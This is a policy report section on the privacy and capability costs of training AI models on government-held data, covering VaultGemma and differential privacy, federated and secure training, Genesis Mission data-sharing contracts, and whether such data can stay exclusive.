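Differential privacy does not stop a model from learning general patterns. A model trained with it can still infer that a 75-year-old man probably has high blood pressure, whether or not his record was in the training data.

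### What privacy cost VaultGemma

VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights that Google released in 2025, was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from start to finish. No stronger one seems to have appeared since. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that Google used the same 13-trillion-token collection as for its ordinary Gemma 2 27B model. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's researchers tested about a million training samples and found no memorisation, while every ordinary Gemma model had memorised some text.

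The table compares VaultGemma with a newer ordinary Gemma model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). The last row comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026).

| Test (per cent) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
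| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy when writing about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google's researchers judged VaultGemma comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 also benefited from newer training methods, so privacy does not explain the whole gap between it and VaultGemma. The gap is widest on TriviaQA, which fits how the method works. Noise hides a fact that appears in only a few passages much more than a grammar rule that appears in millions.

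Training with privacy protection also took a lot of computing. A fixed amount of noise matters less when it is spread over a larger batch, so VaultGemma trained on about 518,000 sequences at a time for 100,000 steps, or 53 trillion tokens in total. That is about four passes through the collection. By the usual estimate, this took more than half as much computing as DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 times as many weights. Google Research's announcement, *VaultGemma*, adds that the noise makes training less stable.

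Noise is a bigger problem for larger models. VaultGemma's noise averaged about 0.0000012 per weight at each training step. Random noise across N weights has a length of roughly that figure times √N, which is 0.04 for a billion weights and 1.2 for a trillion. The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1, and it is usually much shorter because gradients from different examples point in different directions. At a trillion weights, the noise would therefore be larger than the average gradient unless the batches also grew.

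### Scaling laws for private training

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works out how best to use a computing budget under differential privacy. With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, while the best ordinary model has about 10 billion. For moderate privacy (ε between 1 and 10), it is usually best to train on 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per weight, compared with 20 in ordinary training.

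Extra computing also helps little beyond some point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss improved little after 10²⁰ operations, at a model size of 114 million weights. To train a billion-weight model well, McKenna and colleagues suggest collecting data from a billion people, with a looser limit of ε ≈ 10. Only India and China have that many people. England's Foresight model had 243 million weights and used the records of 57 million people, so even a model that small would probably be too large to train with strict protection for every patient.

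These laws come from models that fill in missing words, have at most 778 million weights, and were trained on short passages of ordinary text. The exact sizes might be quite different for medical codes, but the basic constraint would remain because a country cannot increase its number of citizens to offset the noise.

### Protecting a person instead of a passage

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each passage separately, so it is weaker for a document or fact that appears several times in the training data. This is a serious gap for health records, since one patient may have hundreds of notes.

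The billion tokens of doctors' notes in the experiment by Ronaghi and colleagues would fill about 980,000 passages of VaultGemma's length, or about 36 per patient. If each passage had a guarantee of ε = 2, the simplest calculation would give a patient with 36 passages ε = 36 × 2 = 72. The factor e^72 has 32 digits, which is far too large to guarantee the patient any meaningful privacy.

To protect a patient's whole history, the program must clip everything that patient contributes to a step as a single unit. It then has about 27,000 patients to learn from instead of 980,000 passages, and the noise must be large enough to hide a whole history among those fewer units. Knolle and colleagues recommend measuring privacy by patient rather than by record because, even with a strict limit of ε = 1 per record, attacks on some patients succeeded more often than the limit would allow for one record.

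Much of the loss in capability would fall on rare diseases, which are one of the main reasons to want a whole country's records. A model trained with enough noise to hide any one patient can still learn what 10,000 people with diabetes have in common, but the noise will also hide most of what four patients with a rare disease have in common.

### Adding privacy only at the last stage

A public project could avoid much of this capability loss by starting with an ordinary model and using differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on sensitive records. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) describes how to do this with the software Google used for VaultGemma. The model keeps the general ability it gained from the web, and the noise affects only what it learns from those records.

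VaultGemma's developers object that this leaves the original training data unprotected and can create a false sense of security. The objection is fair for personal details on the web, but it matters less for a government trying to protect its own archive. McKenna and colleagues cite several experiments in which private fine-tuning gave strong results. But a hospital's few thousand patients might be too few, and the model would still miss most rare patterns. The loss in capability would therefore mainly reduce the domain advantage the records were meant to provide.

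### Other ways to protect the records

Other methods control who can see the records or use the model. Most of them leave the model free to memorise.

| Method | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Likely cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure data environment | Records, from users who might copy them | Whatever the model has memorised, if it leaves | Little accuracy, but slower work on limited computers |
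| Federated training | Records, which stay with each owner | The finished model, and updates sent during training | Some accuracy if the owners' records differ a lot |
| Encrypted hardware | Records, from the company that runs the computers | The finished model and its answers | Speed more than accuracy |
| Synthetic records | Real records, which stay private | Any real patient the generator has memorised | Rare conditions and unusual combinations |
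| Separate model parts | Each owner's data, when its part is off | Anything memorised in the parts that are on | Patterns that span several owners' data |
| Retrieval with access control | Records, from users without permission | Records that permitted users can find | Skills that only training can teach |

A model trained inside a secure environment, such as the one that held Foresight, need not be less accurate, because training works the same way there as anywhere else. But the environment protects only what stays inside it, so if the developers take the model out, the records it has memorised go with it.

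Knolle and colleagues point out that federated training, the method behind the weapons laboratories' Chandler model, also gives no protection against attacks on the finished model. Someone who sees the weight updates during training may be able to attack those too.

Encrypted hardware keeps data in a sealed part of the processor, so a cloud company can run the training without reading the records. A government could then rent commercial computers to train on sensitive data. The resulting weights are the same as on ordinary hardware and contain the same memorised text.

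A model trained on real patient records can generate synthetic ones. If the model was trained with differential privacy, the synthetic records have the same guarantee, and the government can share them freely. Without that guarantee, a synthetic record may be a copy of a real one. Synthetic records also lose detail. The model that Tonekaboni and colleagues tested produced uncommon medical codes less often than they appeared in the real data, so another model trained on its output would learn even less about rare conditions.

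Retrieval avoids the problem of memorised records because the model never trains on them. It works well when users are allowed to read the documents the system finds, but opening the system to people who aren't is much harder. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds differential privacy to the relevance scores used to select documents. Without that protection, retrieval raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B from 46 to 55 per cent. With ε = 1, accuracy fell to 39 per cent, which is worse than using no retrieval. Most of the benefit came back only at ε = 100, which guarantees almost no privacy.

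### Attribution-based control

The attribution-based control that IFP proposes would combine several of these methods. Data owners could decide which of a model's answers their data supports, and users could decide which sources contribute to the answers they receive. A hospital could let its records help answer questions about cancer treatment but not about insurance, and receive a payment each time. Trask and Strahm, who wrote the proposal, work for OpenMined, a group that promotes this kind of technology.

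One way to build such a system is to give each data owner a separate part of the model. Some models consist of many "experts", sections that handle different inputs, but developers usually train these sections together on mixed data. Here, each owner would have to train its section only on its own data, and the shared sections could not learn from any owner's private records. An intelligence agency could then switch on only the parts an analyst has clearance to use, though the model would miss links between compartments.

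The other way is retrieval, for which IFP has better evidence. It cites two research models, RETRO and ATLAS, that matched OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 with 25 to 50 times fewer weights by looking things up in a database. Keeping knowledge outside the weights can therefore save computing without making a model worse, at least at GPT-3's level of performance.

The proposal also claims that the extra computing would be modest, similar to what HTTPS needs to encrypt web pages on their way to a browser, but it gives no measurement to support this. The claim is plausible for encrypted hardware, where the processor works on unencrypted numbers inside a sealed area. It is much less plausible for homomorphic encryption, another part of the plan, in which the computer does arithmetic on numbers that stay encrypted. HTTPS doesn't require this because the browser decrypts the page before using it.

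The plan also includes differential privacy, and VaultGemma is strong evidence that its overhead is not small. IFP wants DARPA, the US military's research agency, to fund a team to combine the components and test them. That would be a sensible way to measure the whole system's overhead, but until someone does it, a government should not plan on using the extra data with almost no overhead.

### Internal use and public release

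For a model that stays inside an agency, a secure environment with strict access control is usually enough, and the agency can train without adding noise and keep the full benefit of its data. Memorisation does little harm if everyone who uses the model is already allowed to read the records it was trained on. That condition can exclude some of an organisation's own staff. A hospital receptionist, for example, has the appointment details that prompted the model trained on doctors' notes to reveal HIV diagnoses, but may have no right to see those diagnoses. The hospital would have to limit the model to clinicians, or leave the notes out of training and let the model retrieve them under each user's normal permissions.

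A service for the public needs more protection, even if the government keeps the weights. The Technical University of Munich, where several of Knolle's team work, recommends checking the risk to each patient before release, controlling access strictly and using differential privacy in training (TUM, 2026). The operator can also limit the number of questions, watch for attacks and shut the model down, but these controls don't work once people have downloaded the weights. For an open release, the safest choices are a model trained without sensitive records or one fine-tuned with differential privacy that covers all of a person's records together.

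Differential privacy is a poor fit for state secrets. It hides what appears in a single record, but the location of a secret base may appear in 400 reports. Removing any one report would barely change the model, so the model can satisfy differential privacy and still learn the location. An agency that trains on such reports has to keep the weights secret, however much noise it adds.

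## Would the data stay exclusive?

Even if a government keeps its model's weights secret, it can lose its edge if rivals get the same or similar enough data. Officials may share the data, the law may make them publish it, or a company may buy or create a substitute. The most detailed evidence on sharing comes from the Genesis Mission, which involved private companies from the start.

### What companies get from the Genesis Mission

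Under the White House order, the Energy Secretary must draw up standard agreements for sharing data and models with outside partners, decide who owns the results, and vet everyone who gets access. The partnerships must protect federal research assets and "maximize public benefit", two aims that can easily conflict.

By December 2025, 24 organisations had signed memorandums with the Department of Energy, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and xAI (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). The companies' own announcements mostly describe what they will give. In *Google DeepMind Supports U.S. Department of Energy on Genesis*, Kohli and Lue promise scientists at all 17 national laboratories early access to Google's research tools. In July 2026, Google added $40 million of AI use and cloud credits, as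 well as a year of Gemini for tens of thousands of laboratory staff (Kohli and Narain, *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery*, 2026).

The announcements are vaguer about what the companies receive. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a framework for exchanging information and leaves projects to later agreements. It mentions fusion as a field where the laboratories have leading data. Anthropic offers Claude and a team of engineers, and expects Claude to draw on fifty years of the department's research as context, which sounds more like retrieval than training. None of these announcements mentions a right to train a company's general models on laboratory data.

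Two companies outside the original 24 supply models that the laboratories can adapt themselves. Reflection AI signed a memorandum in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Taps Reflection AI for Genesis Mission*. It will provide models for the department to customise with its own data, and will use the department's computers for this work (Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*). Meta (2026) describes how researchers at five laboratories downloaded two of its open image models and trained them further on X-ray images. They did this inside government computing centres, so Meta did not need to see the unpublished images. The models now outline the water vessels in a scan of a grapevine stem in 15 minutes, which used to take experts a month.

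Access has since spread well beyond these companies. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that by summer 2026 the first funding round had given 342 organisations access to the American Science Cloud, a shared platform for the department's data, models and computers. These organisations include universities, private companies and federal laboratories.

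### Who keeps what afterwards

The terms for funded projects are much more specific. In July 2026 the Department of Energy published model contracts, *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), for the winners of its main funding call. The models do not govern the earlier memorandums, and signed versions may differ.

| Material | Standard terms |
|---|---|
| Datasets a laboratory already had | The company may use them only for the project, and must stop when it ends |
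| New data and models | Whoever develops them owns them, and can keep them confidential for five years |
| Weights of a model trained further on project data | The developer, both partners or the company owns them, depending on the option chosen |
| Finished models | Either the company or the government side gets a permanent licence to deploy them in the United States |
| Unpublished results | For two years, no foreign-controlled organisation gets them without the department's approval |

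Suppose a laboratory lends a company 20 years of battery test data. The company cleans the data, trains a model on it and deletes its copy at the end. Under some of the options, the company would own the new weights and could keep selling the model's services. It would still have most of what the model learned from the deleted records. The cleaned data might also count as new, because the contract's definition covers datasets that the partners create or improve.

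The contracts block some leaks. Cloud services and other outside suppliers may not keep the data or train on it, and companies in these projects get no access to classified information. But a simpler version of the contract, for teams that don't need confidentiality, requires both sides to publish the finished data and models under an open-source licence.

### The case for opening federal data

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) argued in March 2026 that the government should share much more of its data, which could speed up American AI as a whole. In its view, US policy has concentrated on chips, which may become less scarce with new suppliers and factories. Leading developers have used up much of the easily available data, and copyright lawsuits have made the rest of the web riskier to use. FAI suggested that the government could ease both problems by preparing its own data and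 working with private partners to make it available.

The White House took a similar view that month. It asked Congress to fund making federal datasets "accessible to industry and academia in AI-ready formats", according to USAFacts, a group that publishes government statistics and welcomed the request. OpenAI had called for wide access to federal data before the Trump administration took office, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls on U.S. Government to Feed Its Data Into AI Systems*.

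The government has good reasons to share its data. Taxpayers have already paid for it, and one developer's use doesn't leave less for others. Private laboratories have far more computing power than any public project, so they could probably do more with the data. Small companies and universities would also benefit, since they can't afford to collect such data themselves.

A government might still want to withhold some of its data. Personal and secret records are the obvious cases, but a state could also trade access to harmless data for cheaper computing, a share of the profits or safety commitments. It loses that leverage once anyone can download the files. Giving data away also subsidises some of the world's richest companies.

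Sharing data at home also conflicts with keeping it from rivals abroad. FAI's *Building the U.S. Data Accelerator* (2026) says the government should strengthen the "data commons", meaning freely available data, which Chinese developers could download as easily as American ones. Yet FAI's *Securing Access to Foreign Data Flows for AI* (2025) recommends exclusive data deals with allies to deny access to geopolitical rivals. A government could reconcile the two by giving data only to approved users. FAI's *A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* suggests providing scientific data through an API, a connection that lets software request data from a server. The server can check who is asking, but an approved user who requests everything gets a full copy.

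### Publication by law

Laws already require governments to share much of their data. The US federal government has no domestic copyright in its own works, and the 2018 Open Government Data Act requires agencies to publish their data in machine-readable form unless they have a reason not to, such as privacy or security. EU law requires free access to several valuable classes of data, including weather, maps and official statistics, and generally stops public bodies from giving one company exclusive rights to reuse their data. A government can still use confidential data itself, so these laws restrict private monopolies more than they restrict a public project.

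Private companies often republish data that governments release. Google Cloud hosts copies of census boundaries and patent records, according to *Future and AI-Ready Data Strategies* (2024). One of its patent datasets stopped at 2014, though, so an agency with an up-to-date version may keep a small lead in recent data.

Laws can also require the government to share models. The 2025 budget law that funds the department's work on AI for science requires the resulting models to go to the scientific community through government, academic and private programmes, according to the Department of Energy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025). Releasing the weights, as planned for Genesis-Science-1, shares a model more widely, because anyone, including the foreign companies that the two-year rule keeps out, can then run it, train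 it further or use it to generate synthetic data. The model contracts exempt open-source releases from that rule.

Even a model with secret weights can lose some of its lead if outsiders can question it. A rival can send it many questions and train another model on the answers, a method called distillation. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal for the US standards agency, NIST, to help companies resist such copying by foreign rivals. If a public model that gave advice on benefits answered a million questions, its answers would reveal much of what it had learned from caseworkers' files, though distillation would not recover the whole archive.

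### What rivals can buy

A rival does not need the government's records if it can buy data that teaches a model the same things. The US government buys much of its data on people and is one of the largest customers of commercial data brokers, according to FAS's *Public Comment on Executive Branch Agency Handling of CAI containing PII*. Private developers can often buy from the same brokers.

| State-held data | Private substitute | Price | What the substitute lacks |
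|---|---|---|---|
| Spy-satellite images | Commercial satellite images | Up to $3.24 billion over ten years, in a 2022 US government contract with Maxar | The sharpest images and analysts' labels |
| Files on individuals | Data brokers' files | As little as 12 cents a person, for US military personnel in 2023 | Verified incomes and long-term outcomes |
| Genetic data | 23andMe's database of about 15 million customers | $305 million, in a 2025 bankruptcy sale | Linked hospital records |
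| Library books | Licensed books | $5,000 a title, in a 2024 HarperCollins deal | Unpublished papers |
| Officials' working methods | Recordings of experts at work | About $64 million for 1,000 people over four months, at $100 an hour | What happened years later |

The last price is an estimate that assumes 160 hours of work a month. It would be a large bill for a university but a small one for a leading AI company.

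Buying and scanning printed books is cheaper than licensing them. Anthropic did this with millions of books, and in June 2025 a US judge held that training on these copies was fair use. If each book costs $20 to buy and scan (a guess), 25.77 million books, as many as the Library of Congress has catalogued, would cost about $515 million. Licensing that many at HarperCollins's price would cost $129 billion. Many rare books are not for sale, but a national library's ordinary published books would give a public project little lasting advantage over a rich competitor.

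Synthetic data and smaller samples can replace some of the remaining data, as NAVER's simulated consultations and LifeSentence's surveys suggest. Epic also already has health records. Foreign governments have data on their own patients and taxpayers, as well as their own archives. Even if China never obtained England's health records, it could train a good model on those of its own much larger population.

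The hardest data to replace are records of past events that no amount of money can repeat, such as the nuclear tests that ended in 1992 or the childhoods of people who are now 60.

### What a contractor learns

A company can benefit from working with state-held data even if it never takes a copy away. OpenAI helped organise an event at which more than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories tried AI models on problems from their own fields and gave structured feedback to guide future systems. Anthropic says it will use what it learns from working with the department to improve its tools. Either company could discover through such work that its model misreads detector logs or stops too early when a simulation crashes, then hire experts and build training environments to fix those weaknesses.

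Engineers also learn how to train on unusual data. Epic, for example, seems to have cut its models' need for data largely by training them better. A contractor that found a better training method while working with government records could use it for any other customer.

Contracts can't easily prevent this. The Genesis model contracts define data as "recorded information", which covers training logs, code and test results but apparently not what an engineer remembers. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law can protect specific secrets, but they are much less useful for stopping people from applying their general experience. A government that tried to ban contractors from using that experience would struggle to hire good ones.

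This kind of leak probably affects a general advantage more than a domain advantage. A contractor that learns how to keep an AI agent organised through a long investigation has a strong incentive to reuse that knowledge, because it is useful to every customer. Very few customers have a use for knowledge of how plutonium ages, and a model would still need the secret measurements.

A public project could reduce the leak by having its own staff adapt open models, as the X-ray researchers did with Meta's, but it would lose the help of the engineers who know the strongest private models best. The government also learns from its contractors. The Institute for Progress expects federal agencies to learn from the Genesis partnerships how to apply AI to research and to their own operations. Whether the government gains more from this exchange than its contractors do depends on how many of its own people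 take part.

### What could keep data exclusive

Secrecy is the strongest protection, but it keeps out most of the people who could improve or use the model. Legal limits on access, such as those for tax returns and census answers, also work well against private rivals, but they restrict the public project almost as much. They mainly give each agency exclusive use of its own files for its own work.

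Continuing to collect data also offers protection, because a stolen or published archive goes out of date. The department's X-ray and neutron facilities produce tens of petabytes a year. According to Meta, some of their detectors have gone from one image every six seconds to 100,000 a second. If the amount of data added to an archive doubled every year, a rival that copied everything in January would have less than half of the archive by December. But the extra images would help only if they showed something new.

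The government also does not own all the data its instruments produce. The department generally gives outside scientists free time on these machines if they publish their results, while companies can pay the full cost and keep their findings private. A rival AI company could apply for time too. To keep an edge, the government would have to reserve time for its own experiments and delay publication. It would then choose which materials to test first, and that choice may be worth more than the old images.

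Closing such facilities or archives would hurt science. The US Geological Survey once charged up to about $600 for a Landsat satellite scene, and sold about 25,000 scenes in its best year. After it made them free in 2008, users downloaded roughly a million in a year. Most of that extra research would not have happened under the old prices, and a ban on outside use would have prevented even more. Outside researchers also find errors in data, so a closed archive may become less accurate.

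Competition could suffer too, especially if a public project relied on one private developer. That company would gain experience and perhaps model weights that its competitors could not match, and the government would depend on it for every later version. Sharing the data with several companies would avoid this but give up the exclusivity that was supposed to produce the edge.

### Would governments pool their data?

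By pooling their data, a group of governments could build a larger exclusive archive than any one of them could alone. If five countries each contributed records from the same number of similar patients with a rare disease, the random error in an average would be 55 per cent lower than with one country's records (1 − 1/√5).

The closest precedent for sharing secret data is the Five Eyes partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which grew out of a 1946 agreement on intercepted communications. Members share a great deal but can hold material back. An agency that receives a partner's report normally needs permission to pass it on. A jointly trained model would make that rule very hard to apply, since one answer could draw on reports from all five countries.

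Members may also want to stop sharing. By November 2025 Britain had reportedly stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it feared involvement in unlawful American strikes. A country that stops sending reports cannot easily remove what a model has already learned from them. Governments may therefore share some reports without allowing partners to train models on them.

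Health networks are more willing to cooperate, mainly because the records stay where they are. The European Medicines Agency's DARWIN EU network sends the same analysis to hospitals and registries in many countries, which run it on their own records and return only the results. Federated learning could extend this to training a model, within the limits of European law on moving personal data. But studying a drug's side effects requires much less of a network's members than building a model with commercial or military value.

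The Genesis terms suggest that the United States would be a difficult partner. The White House order calls on officials to seek international scientific collaborations, but the model contracts count foreign governments and international organisations as "foreign entities", which cannot join a funded team without a waiver. FAI's proposal for data deals with allies would help American companies first. Britain hopes its health records will attract investment and research, so it would presumably want a share of the resulting model or a great deal of money before agreeing to an exclusive deal.

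Each new partner also adds a place from which the data could leak. Suppose every country keeps a full copy and has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing it to a spy, a hacker or a careless contractor. Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak would be 18 per cent with one country (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 64 per cent with five (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Keeping each archive in its own country would reduce that risk, but the partners would still have to protect every copy of the finished model.
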